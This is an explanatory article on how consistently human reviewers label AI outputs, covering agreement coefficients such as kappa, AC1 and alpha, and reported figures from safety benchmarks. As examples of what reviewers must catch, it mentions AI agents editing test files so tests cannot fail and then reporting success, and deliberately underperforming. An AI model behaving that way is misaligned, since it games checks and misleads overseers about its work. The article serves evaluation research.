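# How consistently human reviewers judge AI outputs, and why they cannot read enough to see the full pattern

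## What human reviewers label, and what agreement and pattern mean

Companies that build large language models, and researchers who study them, ask human reviewers (also called annotators, raters or labellers) to read and label what the models write. Reviewers might judge which of two answers is better, whether an answer is safe or harmful, or whether an AI agent did its task honestly or cheated. An item is the material that receives one label. It can be a single response, a pair of responses, or a transcript, which is the full record of a conversation or an agent's run, including the agent's commands and any reasoning it wrote down.

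Developers train models on these labels, and both developers and outside researchers cite them as evidence of how models behave. A label is less trustworthy if a second reviewer, or the same reviewer a month later, would have given a different one. Labelled samples may also reveal only part of a model's behaviour, because reviewers read only a small part of what it produces.

### Four review tasks

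The most familiar task is choosing the better of two responses. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One response recommends cold water and a little white vinegar, and the other recommends a hot wash, which would shrink the wool. The reviewer picks the first. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes two such scales in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models with human judgments. Some interfaces use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while some early projects used an eight-point scale with no tie option and then kept only the winner for training. Lambert also notes that the chosen response only has to be better than the other one. If both responses had recommended a hot wash, the reviewer might still have preferred the clearer one, and the label would look the same.

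In a second task, reviewers mark a single response as safe or harmful. For example, a user complains that the neighbour's dog barks all night and asks which common foods are poisonous to dogs, and the model lists chocolate, grapes and onions. Two sensible reviewers could easily disagree about this response, because pet-care websites publish the same list, but the complaint suggests the user might want to poison the dog.

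When reviewers score against a written rubric, they check a list of criteria instead of giving an overall verdict. A rubric for a summary of a rental contract might give a point each for the monthly rent, the notice period and the rules on repairs, and subtract a point for any claim that isn't in the contract. A summary that covers all three but adds a parking space the contract doesn't mention would score two.

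Reading an agent's transcript for misconduct takes much longer. For example, an agent might be asked to repair a program until it passes its tests. At step 41 of 60, it edits the test file so that the test can no longer fail, and at step 60 it reports success. The reviewer has to notice the edit and then decide whether the agent cheated or fixed a broken test. For the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), contractors and staff at METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reviewed 2,690 agent runs, looking mainly for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

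### What the labels are for

Developers use preference labels in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Lambert's account, they first train a model to follow users' requests, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. A reward model is a second model that predicts which text people would prefer. In the most common type, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls a Bradley–Terry reward model, the difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that a reviewer would choose the first over the second.

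The reward model then scores many responses that no person reads, so a consistent bias in the labels can affect far more responses than the reviewers saw. Lambert lists several such biases, including preferences for longer answers, answers that flatter the user, and answers that begin well. At this stage of training, developers now also use rewards that a program can check, as in mathematics, and preference labels from other AI systems. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

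Developers also use reviewers to test a model before release. The system card published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 lists three jobs for the workers Anthropic engages through outside platforms: selecting preferred responses, evaluating safety, and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Researchers also do some of the reading themselves. For a 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers searched for harmful behaviour by AI agents in simulated workplaces and manually reviewed the transcripts before presenting any as a case.

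The third use is checking automated graders. A language-model grader is a language model instructed to label outputs in place of a person, and the usual test is to compare its labels with human ones. METR built its dataset for this purpose. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the researchers had a model draft rubrics for several kinds of misconduct, rewrote them by hand where needed, tried them on 100 randomly chosen runs, and compared the results with a small set of transcripts they had labelled by hand. Such a comparison counts misses, where the grader fails to flag a true case, and false alarms, where it flags an item without the behaviour. Both counts take the human label as correct, so when the reviewer is wrong and the grader is right, the disagreement is counted as the grader's error.

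### Reliability and validity

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) treats labelling as a form of measurement, like weighing or surveying. Someone defines a concept, turns the definition into instructions, and applies the instructions to items. They should then check whether the result is reliable, meaning that the measurement repeats, and valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. When two reviewers give the same label, their agreement is much stronger evidence of reliability than of validity, because they may share a mistaken assumption or follow the same bad instruction.

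*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes an old study of television. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted programmes into categories of violence and worked hard to get their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of amateur comic clips, in the same category as the action crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. More coders or more careful ones would not have helped, because the problem was what the researchers had told them to count.

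The same problem can arise earlier, in the material that reviewers receive. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) discusses AI agents that developers test on simulated customers. If the simulated customers don't behave like real ones, reviewers can agree on the score for every conversation and still measure the wrong thing.

Agreement remains the standard check all the same, and for an understandable reason: a team can calculate it without knowing the right answers. If the right answers were already to hand, nobody would need the labels. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Most of those who had managed such projects aimed for high agreement, and several acknowledged that it did not show the labels were correct. They felt they needed it for other people to accept their data. (The usual coefficients also correct for the matches that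 chance alone would produce.)

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Harvey and colleagues separate five sources of trouble in labels, and if two reviewers disagree about the dog example, four of them could explain it. One reviewer may have made an error by missing the sentence about the neighbour. The instructions may be ambiguous because they don't cover information that anyone can look up. The user's message may not contain enough to settle the motive, in which case no instruction would help. Or the reviewers may hold different values and so weigh a small risk to a dog against a useful answer differently. The fifth source is the identity of the labeller, as when a team wants human preferences and receives labels from an AI system. Retraining the reviewers reduces errors but does very little about the other four sources.

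Whether a "correct" label exists depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll use a three-part scale. At one end are surface facts, such as how often the name Susan appears in a document, where a disagreement means that somebody miscounted. In the middle are categories that instructions can define well but that still leave some unclear cases. At the other end are judgments that draw on a reviewer's background and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. Kraus and Kroll deny that these have a single correct label, and they would keep the spread of answers as data. That seems right for many preference labels. A label for "the better response" can be valid as a record of what some group of people prefers, but then it matters who the reviewers were. Whether an agent edited its own test file is much closer to a surface fact.

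### One reviewer on two occasions

Agreement between reviewers differs from one reviewer's consistency over time. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) summarises three kinds of reliability distinguished by Klaus Krippendorff, whose work on content analysis much of this field follows. Stability means that one person repeats a label later, reproducibility means that different people give the same label, and accuracy means that labels match a given standard. Poor stability lowers the other two, because a reviewer who labels the same item differently on Monday and Friday cannot match a consistent colleague or a fixed standard on both days.

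Measuring how often reviewers repeat their own labels, as well as how often they match each other, helps distinguish random slips from different standards. If two reviewers hold exactly the same view of what counts as harmful but each slips at random on 10% of items, each would repeat their own label 82% of the time on a second reading (0.9 × 0.9 for two correct labels, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two slips). They would also match each other 82% of the time. If instead each repeats their own label on 95% of items but they match each other on only 70%, random slips cannot produce that gap, so the two reviewers are applying different standards, each quite consistently.

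Few researchers collect the data for this comparison. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and others, who found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, reported any measure of same-person consistency. When asked about it, one of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait between the two readings.

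*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports both how well annotators agreed with one another and how stable their own ratings were when they rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses. They agreed far more on similarity of form than on similarity of meaning. When they rated the same pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, their ratings were highly stable. Annotators who each kept to a different reading of "similar in meaning" would produce this combination of results.

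The format of the question can also shift a person's labels. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge pairs of responses from 720 conversations, both by scoring each response from 1 to 5 and by choosing between the two. The preference implied by a student's scores exactly matched that student's direct choice in 60% of cases. Two students who made the direct choice matched each other 59% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things, but each student did each format only once, so some of the mismatch could be ordinary inconsistency.

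### Pattern and noise

A pattern is a regularity in a set of outputs that would appear again in a fresh sample. Noise is variation in outputs or labels that would not recur. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a long answer once and a short one the next time, and that difference is noise. Disagreement between reviewers can also be noise, but some of it recurs. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), much of the disagreement came from stable tendencies of individual annotators, and particular pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed.

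Some faults are visible in one output. If a model cites a journal article and the reviewer searches for it and finds that it does not exist, that output is enough to establish the fault, though not how often the model makes it. But a model might also write slightly longer answers to one group of users, averaging 210 words for men and 200 for women, while single answers range from 40 to 600 words. None of these answers contains a fault. A hundred reviewers could each read one and correctly pass it, agreeing perfectly, and still miss the pattern. To find it, someone has to know which group each user belongs to, measure the lengths, and collect enough answers to distinguish a ten-word gap from ordinary variation.

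OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, but when OpenAI counted, it found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Later counts showed that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, roughly 78 times as many per response as in ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that signal tended to score outputs with creature words above outputs without them.

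People helped make the discovery. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins in its answers asked colleagues to include the word in their check. "Goblin" is easy to search for, but no single word would reveal that a model gives some users slightly longer or warmer answers, and a reader who comes across a few such answers has little reason to remember them.

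Labels give a fair estimate of prevalence, the share of items in which a behaviour truly occurs, only if the items were selected fairly. In METR's dataset, 1,676 of the 2,690 manually reviewed runs (62%) showed one of the behaviours METR was looking for. But METR had found some of the runs by searching for odd scores and suspicious keywords, and had produced many others by instructing a model to underperform, so the 62% is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave. METR warns against reading the frequency of its labels as a rate for this sort of reason.

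## How agreement is calculated and what the figures can hide

In a sample of AI outputs that nobody has searched for suspicious cases, misconduct is often rare. Two reviewers can then give the same label to almost every item and still disagree about many of the ones that matter. Suppose two people read the same 1,000 outputs from an AI agent, and each flags the outputs in which the agent cheated:

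| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First reviewer passes | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of items that two reviewers label the same way. Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 outputs for cheating. Each flags 20, but only 10 outputs are flagged by both. They both pass 970, so raw agreement is 98%. But each reviewer flags only half of the outputs the other flags, so their agreement on flagged cases is 50%. The 50% is much more useful than the 98% to a team that wants to know whether its reviewers recognise cheating.

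### Kappa and its relatives

Most of the 98% would have come about without any reading. If each reviewer drew 20 outputs from a hat and flagged those, the two would still match on about 961 of the 1,000, simply because most outputs would stay in the hat both times. Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). His coefficient, kappa, is

κ = (Pa − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

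where Pa is raw agreement and Pe is the agreement to expect by chance. Cohen calculates Pe from how often each reviewer uses each label. In the table both reviewers flag 2% of outputs and pass 98%, so Pe is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. It may be easier to think in disagreements. Random flagging at these rates would produce about 39 disagreements and the reviewers had 20, so they removed roughly half of them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

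Cohen's kappa suits two reviewers who both label every item. Larger projects often give each item to three or five people from a bigger pool, and Joseph Fleiss published a measure for these in 1971. Fleiss' kappa is based on how many pairs of labels on the same item match, and it needs the same number of labels for each item. It extends Scott's pi (1955), which pools everyone's labels before calculating Pe, rather than Cohen's kappa. With two reviewers it can differ slightly from Cohen's figure, but here both are 0.49 because each reviewer flagged 20 outputs.

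Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these coefficients. It is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of reviewers, even when some labels are missing. It is also useful for rating scales because it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For the 1,000 outputs, alpha is 0.49 as well. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews the many extensions of Cohen's kappa that had appeared by then. A team can also use these coefficients to compare one reviewer's first and second readings of the same items.

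### The dispute over rare labels

Some statisticians think kappa is misleading when one label is rare. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives the example of two raters who look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118 people, and they disagree about the other 7. Raw agreement is 94.4%, yet Scott's pi is about −0.03. Gwet considers this a paradox because one would expect such raters to be highly reliable.

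He traces the problem to Pe. In his model, each rater is equally accurate on people with and without the trait, and the raters make mistakes independently. Raw agreement then doesn't depend on how common the trait is, but kappa does. Two reviewers who each judge 99% of outputs correctly would have a kappa of 0.96 if half the outputs contained cheating, 0.49 if 1% did, and 0.09 if 0.1% did.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa, but for two labels its chance term is

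Pe = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of items that the reviewers flag. For the 1,000 outputs, Pe is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392 and AC1 is (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392), about 0.98. When two reviewers flag equally often, Cohen's chance term and Gwet's always add up to exactly 1. Here Cohen's is 96.08% and Gwet's is 3.92%. The same 20 disagreements are half of what chance would produce on Cohen's account and about a fiftieth on Gwet's, and that is the whole difference between 0.49 and 0.98.

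The chance term is small because Gwet assumes that a rater either knows the answer or guesses, and that guesses fall evenly on the two labels. Frequent guessing would therefore push the labels towards an even split. If reviewers flag only 2% of outputs, they can't have been guessing often, so chance can't account for much of their agreement.

AC1's weak point is its assumption that unsure reviewers guess as if tossing a coin. A reviewer who can't tell whether an agent cheated, and who has just read 200 harmless transcripts, will probably pass the item. Most labels are then passes even if the reviewer understood little, and AC1 counts the uncertain passes as knowledge. On average, the reviewers who drew labels from a hat have 96% raw agreement and a kappa of zero, but an AC1 of 0.96. Reading the outputs raised AC1 only to 0.98.

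Xie (2013) also argues that AC1 is better than kappa for data of this kind. There is a good case for AC1 if the aim is to summarise how often reviewers match and there is reason to believe they don't pass items by default. But kappa seems better for finding rare misconduct, because a high kappa requires reviewers to flag the same items. Even Gwet's example looks less paradoxical from this angle, because the two raters used the rare category seven times between them and never for the same person.

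Kappa also has defects when labels are rare. A low value can come from poor reviewers or from a sample with very few true cases, and kappa alone can't distinguish the two. It also depends heavily on a handful of items. Suppose each reviewer still flags 20 of the 1,000 outputs. Kappa would be 0.74 if they had 15 flags in common instead of 10, and 0.23 if they had 5, while AC1 would stay between 0.97 and 0.99. If a team publishes the four counts in the table, readers can calculate whichever coefficient they trust and see how few items the result depends on.

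### Several coefficients for the same labels

The disagreement between coefficients is just as large in real data. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, tested how safely language models respond to harmful requests in Arabic. Two experts labelled 1,440 responses, recording whether each was safe, whether it was a refusal, and whether it was in Modern Standard Arabic or one of five regional varieties. Before a third person settled the disagreements, their agreement was:

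| Label | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 85.8% | 0.714 | 0.717 | 0.721 |
| Refusal or not | 90.8% | 0.669 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Variety of Arabic | 98.1% | 0.419 | 0.977 | 0.981 |

PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement to one divided by the number of labels, so it is 50% when there are two. The experts did best on safety and worst on the variety of Arabic when judged by kappa, but the order is reversed in each of the other three columns.

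Abdelnasser and colleagues attribute the low kappa for Arabic variety to the uneven labels. Of the models' 1,440 responses, 1,418 were in Modern Standard Arabic, which raises the chance agreement used to calculate Cohen's kappa. This explanation is correct, but it doesn't show that the experts were good at telling the varieties apart. They disagreed about 27 responses, and only 22 ended up with a regional label. The AC1 of 0.981 mostly reflects how easy the other responses were to label. The kappa is also only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.231 to 0.590.

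For safety, the coefficients are almost equal because unsafe responses weren't rare in the sample. The researchers chose responses so that automated safety classifiers had flagged about half, and the final human labels were "unsafe" for 610 of the 1,440. Under Gwet's model, reviewers accurate enough to agree 85.8% of the time would have a kappa of 0.71 on such a sample, very close to the reported value, but only about 0.32 if 5% of the responses were unsafe. So a kappa from a deliberately balanced sample doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic, where unsafe responses may be much rarer.

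This also makes it hard to attach words to the numbers. Many researchers use the scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), on which a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate", one between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". For the Arabic labels, the experts' agreement on variety would be "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. The boundaries are conventions that don't follow from the formula for kappa or from how many wrong labels are acceptable for a particular use. A level of disagreement that matters little across thousands of training comparisons could be a serious problem when the question is whether a model cheated in one particular run.

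Teams base decisions on these figures. When Abdelnasser and colleagues checked the prompts for their benchmark, two experts first labelled the same 500 prompts for harmfulness and agreed on 94.4%, with a kappa of 0.82. The team then had only one expert label each of the remaining 10,254, which cut the work nearly in half. This seems sensible, but if the 5.6% disagreement rate held for the rest, a second expert would have disputed about 570 of those labels, and the team cannot tell which ones.

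### What agreement implies about accuracy

With some assumptions, a team can estimate how often its reviewers are right without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose each item has one right answer and two possible labels, and each reviewer is right with probability p, independently of the other. As in the earlier example of two reviewers who slip on 10% of items, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

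agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

and, solving for p,

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two reviewers agree on 73% of items, the square root is √0.46, or about 0.68, and p is about 84%. The accuracy is higher than the agreement because either person's mistake is enough to cause a disagreement. At 90% agreement p is about 95%, and at 50% agreement each reviewer might as well be tossing a coin. (The equation has a second solution, 16% in the first example, for reviewers who are usually wrong. Agreement alone can't exclude it.)

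Gwet gives a more general formula for the agreement between two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂: p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). By this formula, 73% agreement also fits one reviewer who is always right and another who is right 73% of the time. This difference in accuracy matters if only one of them labels the rest of the data.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and its failure usually makes reviewers look more accurate than they are. This can happen even if they never talk to each other. Suppose half the items are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other half are so hard that everyone guesses. Two reviewers will agree on all the easy items and half of the hard ones, or 75% in total. The formula then gives an accuracy of 85%, but their true accuracy is 75%.

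Agreement can overstate accuracy when reviewers share a misunderstanding. Suppose two reviewers choose between two labels, and a badly written instruction leads both to the wrong one on a fifth of the items. If each is independently right about 78.5% of the time on the rest, they still agree on 73% of items overall. But each is right on only 63%, not the 84% that the same agreement rate would imply if all their errors were independent.

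The assumption of a right answer also fails for many preference labels. The agreement rate then reflects how widely people share a preference. If 84% of people prefer the same poem in each pair, two people chosen at random will agree about 73% of the time.

Rare labels pose a further problem, because a single accuracy figure combines misses with false alarms. The table of 1,000 outputs fits at least two very different situations. In the first, the agent cheated in 10 outputs, and each reviewer is right about 99% of the time, both on outputs with cheating and on those without. Each catches nearly every real case but also wrongly flags about 10 other outputs. In the second, the agent cheated in 40 outputs, and each reviewer catches only half of them, at random, but never flags an output wrongly. On average, both reviewers flag 10 of the 40, each flags another 10 alone, and both miss the last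 10, which are among the 970 outputs that neither flagged.

Both situations produce the same table (give or take a fraction of an output), and so the same raw agreement, kappa and AC1, even though the agent cheats 1% of the time in one and 4% in the other. Investigating the 20 disputed outputs more thoroughly would tell them apart. If nearly all show no cheating, the reviewers' problem is false alarms, and if all are real cases, there are probably more that both reviewers missed.

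The same trouble arises when researchers test an automated grader against human labels. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) imagine human labels that are right 90% of the time. A perfect classifier would match 90% of them, but so could a classifier that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeated all of the humans' mistakes and made an equal number of its own. To tell these classifiers apart, researchers would have to know how the classifier's mistakes are related to the humans', and Resnick and colleagues doubt it is safe to assume they are unrelated. They also warn that labels that pass the usual thresholds for kappa or alpha can still give misleading scores.

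### Averaging several ratings

When a single rating is unreliable, a common remedy is to collect several and average them. The Spearman–Brown formula, named after Charles Spearman and William Brown, gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rating. For scores on a scale, r is the correlation between two reviewers' scores on the same items. If r is 0.4, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 5 × 0.4 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 0.77.

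The calculation treats each score as the sum of a part that all reviewers share, because they are reacting to the same item, and a personal error. A reliability of 0.4 means that the shared part accounts for 40% of the variance in scores and personal error for the other 60%. Averaging five reviewers' scores leaves the variance of the shared part at 0.40 but divides the variance of the errors by five, from 0.60 to 0.12. The reliability of the average is then 0.40 out of 0.52, or 0.77. Each extra reviewer helps less than the one before. Ten reviewers would give a reliability of 0.87, and twenty would give 0.93.

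However, the shared part includes any bias the reviewers have in common, such as a preference for long answers, which people often have. Suppose that quality accounts for 0.30 of the 0.40 and length for 0.10, and that the two are unrelated. As the number of reviewers grows, the reliability of the average approaches 1, but a quarter of the variance in the averaged scores still comes from length. To reduce that share, a team would have to change the instructions, choose different reviewers, or measure length and adjust for it.

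Majority votes have the same limitation. Three independent reviewers who are each right 84% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 93% of items. But when most voters miss the same cases, the majority misses them too. Abdelnasser and colleagues observed this with three automated safety classifiers. The best classifier matched the final human safety label on 84.7% of responses, but the majority vote of all three matched it on only 67.8%. The other two caught only 23.4% and 6.7% of the unsafe responses, so they usually outvoted the best classifier when it correctly flagged a response as unsafe.

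A majority vote can also hide how divided people are. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always answers "positive", tested on items that 60% of people would label positive. The classifier agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, but its score approaches 100% when it is compared with the majority vote of a very large panel. Where labels record people's opinions, Resnick and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a classifier against one reviewer at a time and averaging the scores.

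### How many reviewers a grader is worth

A company considering replacing reviewers with an automated grader may care less about the grader's absolute score than about how many people it could replace. Resnick and colleagues call this number rater equivalence, defined as the size of the smallest human panel whose combined judgment scores at least as well as the grader.

To calculate how many reviewers a grader is worth, researchers need several human labels for each item. They set one reviewer's labels aside as the target, predict them from the labels of one other reviewer, then two, then three and so on, and score each prediction. They repeat this with many different choices of reviewers and average the scores for each panel size, which gives a curve that normally rises as the panel grows. They then score the grader against the same targets and find the panel size at which the curve reaches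 the grader's score. The result needn't be a whole number. A grader worth 1.96 reviewers does as well as a panel with two people on 96% of items and one person on the rest.

Resnick and colleagues calculated how many human reviewers it would take to match each of three older systems. A classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 7.63 reviewers after they adjusted its probabilities to match how often people saw an attack, and 4.24 without that adjustment. The higher estimate is imprecise because another reviewer adds very little at that level. A classifier that judged the credibility of news events from tweets was worth only 0.48 of a reviewer, so asking one person about every second event would have been roughly as informative. The difference in net upvotes between two images on Reddit predicted which one a person would prefer about as well as 2.39 reviewers did,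 although most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

The number of reviewers that Reddit's votes appear to be worth depends on how well the researchers combine the human labels. One method treated the share of votes in a small panel as a probability, so a single vote for an image became near-certainty that the next person would choose it too. This made the panels look like poor predictors, and Reddit's votes seemed to be worth 11.41 reviewers by comparison. The figure of 2.39 comes from a method that learns from the other items how often a given set of labels is followed by a positive one. If two positive labels and one negative have been followed by another positive label 90% of the time, it predicts 90%.

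Rater equivalence also depends on whose labels serve as the target. A grader that shares the reviewers' liking for long answers will predict their labels better, and so will appear to be worth more reviewers. This is reasonable if the purpose is to predict what those reviewers would say, though a grader might match one group of reviewers much better than another. If the purpose is to find out what really happened, a high rater equivalence could just mean that the grader makes the same mistakes as people. Resnick and colleagues prove that no fixed panel size always gives a classifier the score it would get against the truth, and that a panel of three can rank two classifiers in the wrong order even when a single reviewer would rank them correctly. When the truth can be established, for example by checking whether an agent edited its own test file, they advise scoring against it, even if only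 a small sample can be checked.

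## Agreement rates reported for labels on AI outputs

Recent studies mostly report that two people agree on about 85% of items when they judge whether an AI output is safe, or which of a few actions would be appropriate. Agreement can be much lower when people choose the better of two responses. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study agreed on only 59% of items. But the studies used different samples, numbers of labels and kinds of reviewer, so a gap between two published rates may have little to do with how hard the judgments are.

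### Safety verdicts and choices of action

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 700 moments when an AI agent operating a phone could act safely or unsafely. For example, an agent asked to download a song might reach a subscription page. It acts safely if it asks the user before paying and unsafely if it taps the subscribe button. It might also tap somewhere irrelevant, which is harmless but doesn't show good judgment. Two product-operations professionals labeled a sample of agents' proposed actions as safe, unsafe or failing to do anything useful, without seeing each other's labels, the model's name or the automated score.

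The two professionals agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative outputs, with a kappa of 0.781. They also labelled 40 borderline outputs and agreed on 85.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.748. Borderline outputs are probably harder to judge, but this sample is too small to show whether they are. With six disagreements in 40, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 93%.

These reviewers also had an easier job than someone who reads a whole transcript. Each output they judged was a single proposed action at a moment the researchers had already identified as risky, so they knew where to look. If an agent edits a test file at step 41 of 60, someone reviewing the whole transcript has to find the edit before judging it. Two people could agree on 86% of preselected moments but on far fewer whole transcripts, because one of them missed the important step.

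He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, asked reviewers to make a finer decision by choosing among four actions: allow the help, give it with a warning, ask for more information first (which the researchers call "review"), or refuse. Their benchmark, JudiBench, covers requests, which may include images, and possible answers to them. For example, a user might ask the way to the lift and send a photo of a corridor full of flames and smoke. Giving only directions would be dangerous, and refusing would leave the user stuck, so the best response warns about the fire and explains how to get out.

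Two people from a pool of five labelled each of 27,819 items. The two chose the same action for 85.5% of items, with a kappa of 0.755, and agreed about as often on requests (84.9%) as on answers (86.1%).

He and colleagues also published how often each pair of labels occurred, so agreement can be calculated for each label. When one reviewer chose "allow", the other did too 93% of the time, compared with 83% for "refuse", 75% for "review" and 67% for "warn". Most of the overall agreement comes from the 15,344 items, more than half the total, that both reviewers labeled "allow". One reviewer allowed what the other refused in only 82 cases. The most common disagreement, with 1,468 cases, was over whether acceptable help needed a warning.

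Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, report a similar kappa of 0.786 among three annotators. The annotators labelled responses produced with nine attack methods, most of them designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests. They followed a written safety policy from MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks.

SalamahBench, the Arabic benchmark, reports a kappa of 0.714 for safe and unsafe responses. It is one of four studies of quite different material that report overall kappas between 0.71 and 0.79, which suggests that people who work from written rules can apply safety labels fairly consistently. But the range may not be typical of all labelling work. The researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues felt they needed high agreement for others to accept their data, so teams with low figures may be less likely to publish them, or may revise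 their instructions until the figures improve.

### Ratings of how harmful a response is

Reviewers agree less often when they rate how harmful a response is. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 adversarial prompts to eight models, two generations from each of four companies. Annotators rated each response from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, for a total of 82,256 ratings.

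Exact agreement ranged from 45.7% for responses from Mistral's Pixtral 12B to 79.3% for those from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When annotators disagreed, it was most often by one step, usually between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". Ratings of 1 and 5 for the same response were extremely rare. The exact percentages therefore understate how well the annotators agreed on roughly how harmful a response was.

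The chance-corrected figures are harder to interpret because they can conflict. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.280, the second-lowest of the eight, while AC2, a version of Gwet's AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses, was the highest at 0.964. About 89% of the ratings for this model were "not at all harmful", so the dispute over rare labels applies here too.

A shortage of harmful responses can't fully explain low alphas. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same share of "not at all harmful" ratings, 80.8% and 80.9%, but alpha was 0.936 for GPT-4o and 0.360 for Sonnet 4.5. One possible reason is that GPT-4o's harmful responses were more obviously harmful. Annotators chose one of the top two harm ratings 9.4% of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 4.4% for Sonnet 4.5.

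Refusals may also have raised GPT-4o's alpha. Annotators flagged a plain refusal, such as "I can't help with that", in 7,445 of the 11,852 ratings for GPT-4o but only 119 of the 8,712 for Sonnet 4.5. Ford and colleagues treat refusals as a separate level below "not at all harmful" in their charts of disagreement. If they also did so when calculating alpha, thousands of easily recognised refusals would have increased it for GPT-4o.

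There is good reason to suspect that the agreement figures count refusals as a sixth level. Two people who rated Claude Sonnet 3.5's responses at random, in the proportions reported, would match about 80% of the time on the five-point scale. The reported exact agreement is only 64.5%, and annotators are unlikely to do so much worse than chance. If refusals count as a sixth level, chance agreement falls to about 60% and the reported figure makes sense. If so, some of the difference in agreement between models comes from how often each model refused rather than from how well people can judge harm.

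Ford and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from inherent ambiguity in some models' outputs rather than random noise or annotator error. Disputes were concentrated between neighbouring ratings, which fits this interpretation but would also fit annotators who hesitate between 1 and 2 and would choose differently on a second reading. Different groups of annotators rated the older and newer models, so some of the drop in alpha from 0.936 for GPT-4o to 0.276 for GPT-5 could come from the change of annotators.

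### Figures that do not compare one person with another

Some published percentages measure how often reviewers match a dataset's labels rather than how often they agree with each other. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) created a safety benchmark in 13 language settings from regional AI regulations. Five language models labelled each item by whether it broke a particular rule, and the researchers kept only items that at least four models labelled the same way. They then sampled 20 items of each of four types in every language and asked ten people to label each one. On average, the human labels matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time.

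The 81.6% average doesn't determine how often two of the people would agree with each other. If people had the same 81.6% chance of matching the dataset's label on every item, two of them would agree on about 70% of items (0.816² + 0.184²). But if all ten people accepted the dataset's label on 81.6% of items and rejected it on the rest, they would always agree with each other, and all ten would consider the benchmark's label wrong on nearly a fifth of the sampled items. Benchmark users would need more than the average to know which case is closer to the truth.

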